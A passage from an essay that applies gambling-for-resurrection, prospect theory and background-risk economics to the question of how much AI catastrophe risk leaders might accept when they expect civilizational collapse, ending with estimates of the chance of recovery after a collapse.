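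Some of the forces that restrain distressed banks are probably weaker for AI companies. Customers and staff can leave a reckless AI company, and its managers have reputations to protect, but it has no depositors who could withdraw their money at short notice. Regulators monitor a bank's capital and can take over the bank before that capital runs out. An AI company that is short of money doesn't get the same kind of supervision, although its decisions may need checking most at that point.

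Schneier on Security's proposal to turn failed AI companies into national laboratories could strengthen or weaken the incentive to gamble. Executives would have more reason to gamble before a takeover if they expected to lose everything in it, and less if they expected to keep their jobs and continue their research.

### Whether risk follows the leader's prospects or the world's

One can tell the two motives apart by watching what makes a leader take more risk. A leader who gambles for resurrection does so when their own position gets worse, even if the world is becoming safer, while one who tolerates AI risk because of background danger does so when the world becomes more dangerous, even if their company is thriving.

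Comparing companies at the same moment helps because they all face the same background risk. Ben-David and colleagues likewise compared distressed banks with healthy ones, quarter by quarter. If AI companies that are short of cash or falling behind do less safety testing than their richer rivals, background risk can't explain the difference, unless their leaders are also more pessimistic about it.

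Researchers could examine the gambling theory by measuring how much time companies allow for testing before a release. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time, but a general decline could have many causes, including the soaring cost of the computing power that testing needs. Researchers would therefore need figures for each company, along with its funding and its position relative to competitors. They could also check whether a struggling company tests more carefully after it raises new money.

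People who accuse AI companies of gambling with others' lives may mean ordinary moral hazard rather than gambling for resurrection. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". These are two of the most successful companies in the field, whereas the theory of gambling for resurrection predicts the worst gambles from companies that are losing. A successful company can still endanger other people for enormous profits, but that moral hazard doesn't depend on expecting any kind of doom.

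Axios also reports that AI executives and researchers are urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. This is some evidence that they think the danger threatens them as well as other people. The evidence is weak, however, because a leading company might support restraint to stop competitors from catching up, and a trailing company might support it to stop the leader.

Sometimes a leader's prospects and the world's get worse together. A war that cut off the supply of computer chips, for example, could bankrupt an AI company and raise the danger to civilization. A leader in trouble may also sincerely come to believe that the world is in trouble, so forecasts the leader made before the trouble began would help, as they would with motivated pessimism.

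A more direct test is to make the decision maker bear the whole loss. If the bank's owners had to pay all its debts themselves, they would have no financial reason to trade 95 for a gamble worth 58. If people still take such gambles when nobody else shares the loss, an agency problem cannot be the reason.

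## The case that seeing only losses distorts judgment

Gamblers often take worse bets when they are losing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) describe someone who has lost $140 at the race track and is considering a final $10 bet on a long shot at odds of 15 to 1. If the bettor has accepted the day's losses, the bet looks like a chance to win $140 at the risk of losing $10. Otherwise, it looks like a chance to break even, and being down $150 feels hardly worse than being down $140, so the bettor is more likely to take it. Long shots are in fact most popular in the last race of the day.

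Nobody else pays for this bettor's losses, so there is no agency problem. Someone who expects civilization to collapse might see AI similarly, as a last chance to get back to the world they had counted on. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain choices like the bettor's, predicts this for some people who expect collapse and the opposite for others.

### How prospect theory works

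Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, often their present situation. The same change matters less the further it is from that point. Winning $20 instead of $10 feels like a bigger improvement than winning $120 instead of $110, and losing twice as much feels less than twice as bad. People therefore tend to choose a sure gain over a gamble, but to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss.

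According to the theory, people also dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion. They also give small probabilities too much weight in their choices, and moderate and large probabilities too little.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, turned these ideas into formulas. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and

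v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent makes each extra unit count for less, and the 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, for example, and a 60% chance gets about 52%. If a gamble either produces x or leaves a person at the reference point, its value is w(p) × v(x).

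The numbers in the formulas are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who made a long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. They help show what the theory implies, but there is little reason to expect them to fit decisions about civilization precisely.

### One choice seen from three baselines

Suppose everything people value in today's world is worth 100 points. Without AI, civilization will certainly lose half of it. With AI, there is a 60% chance of losing everything and a 40% chance of losing nothing. The average loss is 60 points with AI and 50 without, so anyone who compares only the averages will refuse the AI.

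Someone who measures from today's world sees only losses:

- The sure loss of 50 has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88 ≈ −70.4.
- The 60% chance of losing 100 has a value of 0.518 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) ≈ −67.1.

This person prefers the AI, although its average loss is larger. Someone who measures from total collapse sees the same outcomes as gains:

- The sure gain of 50 has a value of 50^0.88 ≈ 31.3.
- The 40% chance of gaining 100 has a value of 0.370 × 100^0.88 ≈ 21.3.

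This person refuses the AI and keeps the half that is certain to survive. They would accept an AI risk of at most about 29%, compared with 64% for the person who measures from today.

Someone who has accepted the collapse may more naturally use a third baseline, the half-ruined world they expect. Compared with that world, doing nothing brings no gain or loss, while AI brings either a gain of 50 or a loss of 50. Loss aversion now counts against the gamble, and the highest acceptable risk is about 21%.

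So prospect theory predicts that people will tolerate more AI risk when they expect a severe collapse but still judge outcomes against a healthy world. It predicts that people who have accepted the collapse will usually try to protect what they will have left. The next table shows the same calculation for a milder and a more severe collapse.

| Certain loss without AI, out of 100 | Highest acceptable AI risk, comparing averages | Measured from today | Measured from the expected collapse | Measured from total collapse |
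|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 64% | 21% | 29% |
| 80 | 80% | 93% | 63% | 83% |

The person who measures from today always accepts the most risk. But when the expected loss is only 10, even this person is more cautious than the averages justify, because they give too much weight to a small chance of losing everything. With these formulas, seeing only losses makes people reckless once the sure loss exceeds about a quarter of what they have.

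The last row is an exception to the rule that accepting collapse makes people more cautious. Someone who measures from total collapse and can save only 20 points for certain will accept slightly more risk than the averages justify, because a small chance of saving everything appeals to them like a lottery ticket. The formulas are least reliable for very small and very large probabilities, so the 1% and 2% in the first row are rough.

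### Why the kind of collapse matters

The distortion disappears if the collapse and the AI catastrophe are equally bad. Suppose a person thinks extinction is 20% likely without AI and 10% likely with it. The choice is between two chances of the same loss if the baseline is today, or two chances of the same gain if the baseline is extinction. In prospect theory a higher probability always gets a higher weight, so the person chooses AI from either baseline, which is also the option with the better odds of survival.

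Seeing only losses can therefore distort the choice only when the person fears something milder than an AI catastrophe, such as bankruptcy, national decline or a collapse that leaves survivors. Thiel's worry about stagnation is a particularly good candidate, because anyone who judges outcomes against the expectation that their children will be better off will see an economy that stops growing as a loss, even if nobody becomes poorer.

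The person must also be nearly certain of the loss. If the chance of losing half of everything falls from 100% to 50%, the highest AI risk that someone who measures from today would accept falls from 64% to about 19%, which is below the 25% at which the average losses are equal. On these figures, someone who thinks collapse has a 50% chance of happening would be too cautious about AI.

Tversky and Kahneman found that certainty has a similar effect on choices about deaths. In a question about an epidemic, most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When both probabilities were ten times smaller, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The option with 75 deaths at stake has fewer expected deaths in both cases, but most people chose it only when the deaths were uncertain.

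People can also treat a loss as certain when it isn't. In another version of the question, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, and there was a 10% chance that it did. In that case, 75 people would certainly die under one program, while the other carried an 80% chance that 100 would die. Overall, the choice was between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, but people answered as if the dangerous virus were already confirmed.

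Someone arguing for AI can distort listeners' judgment in this way by first asking them to suppose that civilization is failing and then asking what they would risk to save it. Schmidt, with "anyway," and Musk, with "1000%," both present the loss as settled. A listener who thinks collapse is only 30% likely may still answer as though it were certain.

### Which baseline people use

The original theory has no firm rule for finding a person's reference point, so it is hard to test on people who expect collapse. One can say they measure from today if they gamble on AI, or from the collapse if they don't. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes a rule that is more useful because it can be tested, namely that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected to happen.

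Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, apply the rule to someone who has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can avoid it by paying $55 for insurance:

- If the person had expected to pay nothing, the $55 is a sure loss, and they prefer to take their chances.
- If the person had expected to pay the $55, paying it is neither a gain nor a loss. Refusing the insurance now means an even chance of being $45 worse off or $55 better off than expected. If losses count twice as much as gains, they buy the insurance.
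- If the person had expected to face the risk itself, either result partly matches their expectations. The risk bothers them less, and in the simplest version of the model they would pay no more than $50, which is the average loss.

By the same reasoning, people who have only just concluded that civilization is in trouble are the most tempted to gamble on AI, because they still compare the future with the prosperous one they had expected. Someone who has expected a collapse for decades should be more protective of what will remain. Someone who has long thought the future could go either way should be close to neutral and judge AI mostly by its odds.

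Some evidence from decisions about real money fits this pattern. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study of the television show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants choose between a sure sum from a "bank" and an unknown prize that can be very large. Contestants who had received bad news in the last few rounds turned down better offers than other contestants did. In an experiment they also cite, people earned money in one session and returned weeks later, knowing they might lose some of it. Most of them avoided risk even when a loss was likely. Prospect theory with today as the baseline predicts that they would gamble.

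Neither result shows how long people take to get used to the prospect of a ruined civilization. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that someone who learns five minutes in advance that they won't receive a long-expected $100 believes the news at once but still feels the loss five minutes later. Their theory doesn't specify how quickly new beliefs become the reference point. People may also forecast collapse without ever adjusting to it. A person who says that civilization has twenty years left but keeps paying into a pension may still, for most purposes, judge gains and losses against a healthy world.

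Accepting the collapse may not bring caution either. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which people's feelings about the reference point helped predict their choices. People who felt good about it were often loss averse, as prospect theory predicts, but those who felt bad about it were often gain seeking, meaning that possible gains influenced them more than possible losses.

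Hardly anyone feels good about a ruined civilization. If the finding applies here, someone who has taken the collapse as their baseline could give more weight to the chance that AI will reverse it than to the chance that AI will kill everyone. The 21% limit in the example depends on losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains, so it would be too low for such a person. If gains and losses counted equally, the limit would be close to 50%. This is the most serious doubt about the prediction that resigned people protect what is left, and it is a reason to measure how people feel about the future they expect as well as what they forecast.

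### How well the findings hold up

The 1979 paper used 20 choices about money, and between 64 and 141 students and university staff in Israel, Sweden or the United States answered each one. Two years later, Tversky and Kahneman tested how wording affects choices about lives. They asked 152 students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the first program.

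Another 155 students read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die for certain, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option. The change in wording had lowered that share by 50 percentage points. University faculty and physicians showed the same kind of reversal, so expertise doesn't seem to protect much against it.

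When the probability of the gain or loss was 50% or more, the 25 graduate students in the 1992 study avoided risk in 88% of their choices about gains and sought it in 87% of their choices about losses. They received a flat fee, but Tversky and Kahneman report that people who play for real money usually make similar choices.

In a much larger test, *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the combined sample, 94% of the results replicated. Of the effects measured in individual countries, 77% were smaller than in 1979.

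The reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, matters most here but was the least reliable result. It appeared in 73% of the tests across questions and countries, while the other five effects appeared in every country. One pair of questions showed it in only 16% of countries. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that people had no clear preference about the gains in that pair, so there was nothing to reverse. That is plausible, but it also means that the effect depends on a clear preference, which many people may not have about something as unfamiliar as AI risk.

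Even a reliable average is weak evidence about any one person. In the replication, some people chose the riskier option for both gains and losses, and others accepted the sure loss. The disease problem compared two separate groups, so it doesn't show how many people would have changed their answer if they had seen the other version. A leader who accepts a high AI risk may belong to the minority who simply like risk.

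People also become cautious about losses when the chance of losing is small. In the 1992 study, the students avoided risk in 80% of their choices about losses with a probability of 10% or less. They typically treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, although the average loss is only $4. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or 2% may therefore find it disproportionately frightening. The theory predicts reckless gambling mainly among people who think both the collapse and the AI catastrophe are likely.

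None of these experiments involved extinction. In the disease problem, 600 strangers die in a country that otherwise carries on, and the students knew that nobody would die because of their answers. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that baselines matter less as the stakes rise. In their example, a person with about $1 million faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. Depending on what they had expected, they would pay $19 to avoid the gamble or demand $33 more than its average value to give it up. If the gamble were for $500,000, they would pay between $128,000 and $136,000 to avoid it, whatever they had expected.

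If choices about extinction worked like this, the difference between 64% and 29% would mostly disappear. But Kőszegi and Rabin chose the formulas in their example so that the ordinary value of money would dominate when the stakes are large. The example shows how baselines could stop mattering, but it isn't evidence that they do. Losing billions of lives may also differ from losing half of one's own fortune because it is much harder to picture. People who can't picture how a terrible loss differs from a total one may be especially prone to treat the two as nearly the same.

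### Whether the gamble is a mistake

Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of wording to a change of viewpoint. If one mountain is taller than another, it should stay taller when a person looks from somewhere else, and a rational preference should be equally stable. They also showed that unstable preferences can cost people money. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
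- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) both took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. This is good evidence that the more popular combination was a mistake, since people didn't choose it when they could see the combined outcomes.

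People who are willing to gamble on AI can check whether framing affects their preference by describing the choice once in terms of losses and once in terms of gains. Accepting a 10% risk of extinction from AI to escape a 20% risk from other causes is the better choice under either description. Someone who prefers it may be wrong about the risks, but the preference doesn't depend on the wording.

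The test is more demanding when the collapse would be milder than extinction. Suppose someone would accept a 60% chance of losing everything to avoid a certain loss of half. The test asks them to imagine that everything is already lost, and that they can either save half for certain or take a 40% chance of saving it all. If they still prefer the gamble, they must value the half-ruined world at less than 40% of today's. They might believe, for example, that the survivors would live under a permanent tyranny. Other people can dispute that judgment, but it isn't an effect of framing.

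If the person's answer changes, they don't yet have a settled tolerance for AI risk. To settle on one, they have to decide how bad the collapse would be compared with extinction. If the collapse is only a hundredth as bad, a gamble at 60% would be a terrible mistake.

The same test can also reveal too much caution. If AI carried a 40% risk and the collapse would certainly cost 50 points, the average loss would be lower with AI, but someone who measured from total collapse would refuse it. If half of everything is worth half as much as all of it, refusing would also be a distortion. So evidence that pessimists see only losses would not prove that people with another baseline judge the risk correctly.

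Bostrom's two analogies for AI also suggest different baselines. A person playing Russian roulette starts in good health, while a heart surgery patient's health is already failing. The analogy people hear may influence how much risk they accept, but neither is evidence of how badly off civilization is.

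## The case that background danger calls for more care

Prospect theory predicts that some people who face losses will gamble, but an older economic theory, in which people judge outcomes by their total wealth, mostly predicts that they will be more cautious. Someone who might lose their job next month has good reason to keep their savings out of risky shares, because losing both the job and the savings would be much worse than losing either. If AI is like the shares, people who expect trouble from other causes should accept less AI risk than people who think the world is safe.

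### How one risk makes another harder to bear

Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, worked out when this reasoning holds. They consider background risks that a person can't avoid and that bring no gain on average. They call a person risk vulnerable if every such risk makes them more averse to any other independent risk.

In symbols, let u be the person's utility, w their wealth, x a risk they can refuse and y the background risk. Let E stand for the average over all outcomes. A risk-vulnerable person who would refuse x by itself also refuses it alongside y:

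if E[u(w + x)] ≤ u(w), then E[u(w + x + y)] ≤ E[u(w + y)].

Whether this holds depends on absolute risk aversion, r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), which measures how much a person with wealth w dislikes a small bet of a fixed size. Gollier and Pratt show that people are risk vulnerable if r falls as wealth rises and

r″ ≥ r′r.

The right-hand side is negative when r falls as wealth rises, so the condition holds whenever r falls quickly at low wealth and more slowly at high wealth. In other words, poor people dislike a fixed bet more than rich people do, and a given increase in wealth reduces that dislike most among the poorest.

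Logarithmic utility meets the condition, since r = 1/w. Suppose someone with this utility has 100 and faces an even chance of winning or losing 20. The bet is worth as much to them as a sure √(120 × 80) ≈ 98.0, so they would pay about 2.0 to avoid it. Now add an unavoidable even chance of gaining or losing 50. The most they would pay to avoid the original bet, π, satisfies

(150 − π)(50 − π) = √(170 × 130 × 70 × 30),

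which gives π ≈ 3.5. The background risk makes them richer as often as poorer, but the bet becomes much more frightening at 50 and only a little less so at 150. They will also turn down some bets that they used to accept. Before, they would have risked 20 on an even chance of winning anything over 25. Now they need to win more than 30.

People don't have to weigh probabilities correctly for background danger to make them more careful. *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility* (Freeman, 2017) finds the same effect in a model where people give some probabilities too much or too little weight, as in prospect theory. But people do have to be risk averse, so the effect doesn't apply to the bettor chasing losses at the race track.

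The stake must also be a fixed amount. If the person were betting 20% of whatever they ended up with, they would give up about 2% of their wealth to avoid the bet, with or without the background risk. An AI accident that crippled the economy might well destroy a share of whatever existed at the time. In that case, background risk would be no reason for extra care under logarithmic utility.

### When society faces several catastrophes

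People who are more risk averse than this have a reason for extra care even when disasters destroy a share of everything. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with a small example. Consumption is 1 today, and a disaster will certainly halve it later. Welfare is −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption later. Society can prevent the disaster by giving up a share s of its consumption in both periods.

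- If this is the only disaster, welfare is −3 without prevention and −2/(1 − s) with it. Prevention is worth up to a third of consumption.
- If a second, unavoidable disaster will also halve consumption, welfare is −5 without prevention and −3/(1 − s) with it. Preventing the first disaster is now worth up to 40%.

The second disaster leaves less for the first to destroy, but it also makes people poorer, so they value what is left more. The value of prevention rises only if relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth, is above 1. Here it is 2, and Martin and Pindyck note that economists in finance and macroeconomics usually assume between 2 and 5. With logarithmic utility it is exactly 1, and prevention is worth 29% with or without the second disaster.

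The conclusion changes if society can prevent both disasters. It would give up at most 60% of consumption to prevent both, not 80%. If each costs 35% to prevent, preventing one raises welfare from −5 to −4.62, but preventing both raises it only to −4.73, because people who have already given up 35% find the next sacrifice more painful. Background danger is therefore a reason to spend more on AI safety if it is unavoidable, but it can be a reason to spend less if society is already paying heavily to prevent it.

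Martin and Pindyck also apply a fuller model to seven possible catastrophes, including a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change, but not AI. With relative risk aversion of 2, eliminating the virus is worth 16% of consumption for ever. Eliminating all seven is worth 34%, less than the 46% total of their separate values. The best policy in the model is to prevent all but climate change and earthquakes. With relative risk aversion of 4, the best policy includes preventing climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call these numbers rough, and they are more useful as a warning against judging any one catastrophe by itself. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), they also find that the risk of pandemics makes people willing to pay more to reduce economic risks.

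These models support spending more on safety, but they are less useful for deciding whether to accept the dangers of AI in exchange for future wealth. In the two-period example, people give up consumption today for safety later. If the benefits and dangers of AI both came later and were proportional to the size of the economy, the second disaster would shrink them by the same proportion and the choice would stay the same.

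Unlike extinction, the disasters in these models also leave survivors, who are poorer and so have more reason to protect what remains.

### Why fatal dangers are different

Economists use a separate model for risks of death, which Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, set out. Let p be the chance that a person dies soon. The person's utility from wealth w is uₐ(w) if they live and u_d(w) if they die, where u_d covers what they leave to others and anything they spend before death. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which they would trade money for a small reduction in p:

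(uₐ − u_d) / ((1 − p)uₐ′ + p × u_d′).

The top of the fraction is how much better it is to live than to die. The bottom is the average usefulness of one more dollar. A dollar is normally more useful to someone who survives, so the bottom shrinks as p rises and the value of safety goes up. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser named this the dead-anyway effect. People who will probably die may as well spend their money to improve their chances. Someone who doesn't care what happens to their money after death will pay twice as much for a given reduction in risk when p is 50% as when it is close to zero, and ten times as much when p is 90%.

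If civilization is in the same position, expecting doom is a reason to give up a great deal for any improvement in the odds, including safer AI. But the formula assumes that lowering p by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by a full point. The gain may be smaller if another danger could still destroy civilization.

In *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2001), Eeckhoudt and Hammitt consider a person who must survive two dangers, one with probability p and another with probability Π. The chance of surviving both is S = (1 − p)(1 − Π), so the value of reducing p becomes

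(1 − Π)(uₐ − u_d) / (S × uₐ′ + (1 − S) × u_d′).

If Π is 50%, half of the people a safety measure saves from the first danger die from the second, so the measure is worth less. Economists call this the why-bother effect. The table compares the two effects for someone who considers a dollar half as useful if they die. It shows the value of a small safety improvement, where 1 is its value to someone who faces no other danger.

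| Chance of dying from another cause | If the improvement adds its full amount to survival | If the person must also survive the other danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 0.18 |

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt found that small background risks hardly matter, while large ones can matter a lot. AI and the other dangers to civilization mostly fit the last column, because a world that avoids an AI catastrophe can still have a nuclear war.

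The why-bother effect also requires money to have some use after death. If u_d′ is zero, 1 − Π cancels out of the formula and the second danger makes no difference. This applies to extinction, which leaves nobody to inherit anything. If AI safety reduces only the wealth people would have later, a second danger of extinction lowers the chance that they enjoy that wealth and the chance that the safety helps them by the same proportion, so it doesn't justify taking less care. But if safety makes people worse off now, for instance because patients wait longer for a new medicine, they would benefit from avoiding that harm even if civilization ended later. Expecting doom then does weaken the case for caution.

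Dockins, Maguire and Simon (2006) reviewed this research for the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Willingness to Pay for Environmental Health Risk Reductions* and concluded that theory alone can't determine whether people in greater danger value safety more. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that the answer depends on how much people care about their heirs and what insurance they can buy.

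The survey evidence is also mixed. DeShazo and Cameron (2005), in *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, asked over 1,600 people to choose between programmes to reduce their risk of serious illnesses. People were less interested in preventing an illness if they thought they were more likely to get a different one, as the why-bother effect predicts. But those who had already had an illness could be more than three times as interested in preventing its return. In another survey, which Dockins and colleagues describe, Americans who had recently needed hospital treatment for a heart or lung condition would pay 63% more than others to reduce their risk of death, though Canadians in the same position would not.

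All these answers concern people's own health. If people treat dangers to civilization the same way, someone who fears nuclear war much more than AI may give AI safety too little attention.

### Whether pessimism raises the stakes

People who want to prevent human extinction often cite high estimates of the danger to show how important their work is. David Thorstad argues that a high estimate usually has no such effect. His simplest model, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that the risk of extinction is always r per century. Let V be the expected value of the future. Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later risks:

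1. Surviving this century brings v and then the same future again, so V = (1 − r)(v + V), which means that v + V = v/r.
2. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
3. The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The value is the same because cutting a higher risk by the same fraction is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter.

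By contrast, removing one percentage point of risk is worth a twentieth of a century when r is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%. A fixed-size reduction fits AI better, since an extra year of testing doesn't remove more AI risk when nuclear war is more likely. Permanent danger from other causes therefore makes AI safety less valuable, much as the why-bother effect does for one person. Thorstad's other variations generally weaken the pessimist's case further. For example, if each century would be better than the last, even more value is at stake in a safer world. He defends the same conclusion in *High risk, low reward*.

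The main exception is a danger that will pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that civilizations might be in danger until they learn to control their technology. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. But the value falls to about three centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, and to barely more than a tenth of a century if it lasts 50.

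Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. He considers three reasons for expecting it to:

- **Wisdom.** People may become wiser and cooperate better, but he sees no sign of a change large enough to reduce the risk by the huge factor required.
- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model suggests that richer societies will spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model blames consumption for the danger, whereas the greatest dangers come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.
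- **Space.** Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the danger.

He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, because the question is too large for his paper. But it is the most important possibility for someone deciding how much AI risk to accept.

The stakes can also be high even if Thorstad's doubts are justified. Someone who gives the two-century scenario only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a permanent 20% risk, should value the same cut at about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to be permanent. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about uncertainty, citing the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to rule out humanity surviving for a billion years. The reply adds that even a constant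 risk might be well below 0.1% a year. At a tenth of that rate, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years instead of 1,000, which would make any fixed reduction in AI risk ten times as valuable.

### Whether AI adds a danger or removes one

The argument for extra care assumes that AI is independent of the background risk. If AI would help most when things go badly, it is closer to insurance. In the example with wealth of 100, suppose the bet of 20 always wins when the person loses 50 to the background risk, and always loses when they gain 50 from it. The bet leaves them with 130 or 70, instead of the 150 or 50 they would have without it. They would pay about 8.3 to take this bet, although they would pay 3.5 to avoid an independent one.

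Extinction works similarly. Let b be the background risk, p the risk of AI catastrophe and s the share of the background risk that AI would remove if it succeeded. In a choice between launching AI now and never launching it, launching improves the chance of survival when

p < sb / (1 − (1 − s)b).

| Background risk | AI removes none of it | AI removes a quarter | AI removes half | AI removes all |
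|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

If AI removes none of the background risk, people have no reason to accept any AI risk for the sake of survival, however high the background risk is. They might still accept some for AI's ordinary benefits, and permanent danger can make them accept more because they have a shorter expected future to lose. If AI would make the other dangers worse, s is negative, and even a system with no risk of its own would lower the chance of survival.

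Someone who expects collapse therefore has to identify its likely cause before deciding how much AI risk to accept. A person who fears an engineered pandemic and believes AI would lead to a reliable defence has a reason to accept more risk. A person who expects governments to fail at everything has much less reason to, because AI would help only if those same governments used it well. Whether AI would remove the main dangers is an empirical question.

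Even people who firmly believe that AI will save civilization have strong reasons for care. Suppose a successful AI would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% a century to 0.01%. Success would then be worth about 10,000 centuries of expected survival, so lowering the risk of AI catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth about 100 centuries. If AI left the 20% risk in place forever, the same improvement would be worth only about 4% of a century. People who expect AI to save civilization should therefore accept more AI risk if they have no better option, but they should also place more value on finding one.

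## How large the other dangers are and whether AI would remove them

The most AI risk a person should accept for the sake of survival depends on the background risk b and the share s of it that a successful AI would remove. If AI would remove half the background risk, the now-or-never formula gives a limit of 33% when b is 50%, but only about 5% when b is 10%. People who say that civilization is failing seldom estimate b or s. Researchers have tried to estimate b and the chance that people would recover from a collapse.

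### When people could recover

Let c be the chance of recovery after a collapse. Someone who cares only about whether humanity has a long-term future should replace b with b(1 − c). A 50% chance of collapse with an 80% chance of recovery then counts as a 10% risk. The table shows the limits for someone who thinks collapse is 50% likely.

| Chance of recovery | What the 50% counts as | Highest acceptable AI risk if AI removes half the danger | If AI removes all of it |
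|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 97% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

This counts a collapse with recovery as no loss, even though billions might die. If such a collapse is a tenth as bad as extinction, the 50% in the third row counts as 14%, and the limit for an AI that removes half the danger rises from 5% to 7.5%. People who care only about those now alive would leave c out.

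Recovery also has to mean more than rebuilding industry, so c should include only the chance that people regain their long-term prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that even a recoverable one could coincide with a permanent loss of human power.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers three catastrophes. She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half of all people died but buildings, roads and power lines survived. It would still be very unlikely if 90% died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. In her view, extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. Leftover food and goods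 would give survivors between a year and a decade to learn to feed themselves.

Her other main reason is that survivors would be scattered. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a change in the climate could threaten all of them at once. If the survivors instead lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that such a large group would be that likely to die out.

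Rebuilding is harder than surviving. In a separate draft, Rodriguez notes that farming began independently in several places, so it would probably begin again, whereas the industrial revolution happened only once. She guesses that survivors, helped by the tools, books and materials around them, would regain modern technology in 100 to 3,700 years on optimistic assumptions, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic ones. If natural dangers were the only extinction threat in the meantime, at one chance in 870,000 a year, the survivors would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering.

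That result is too optimistic, because people rebuilding a civilization could also fight another war or stay poor indefinitely. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020. When she posted it more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She had come to think lasting stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. Still, an 80% chance of recovery is already much more pessimistic than her estimate.

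A recovery may not last, either. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. The simulated societies collapse when they run out of resources or suffer a random disaster. In one scenario, the resources last 240 years. Society then lies dormant for a century, regains a tenth of its original resources, uses them up in 24 years and collapses again. This cycle repeats, and society is an active technological civilization for only about 38% of the millennium.

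Blanco and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to suit each scenario rather than measuring them, and every simulated society restarts within about a century, so the simulation can't show how likely recovery is. But it is a reminder that people who count on recovery should also allow for another collapse afterward.

### Two sets of estimates

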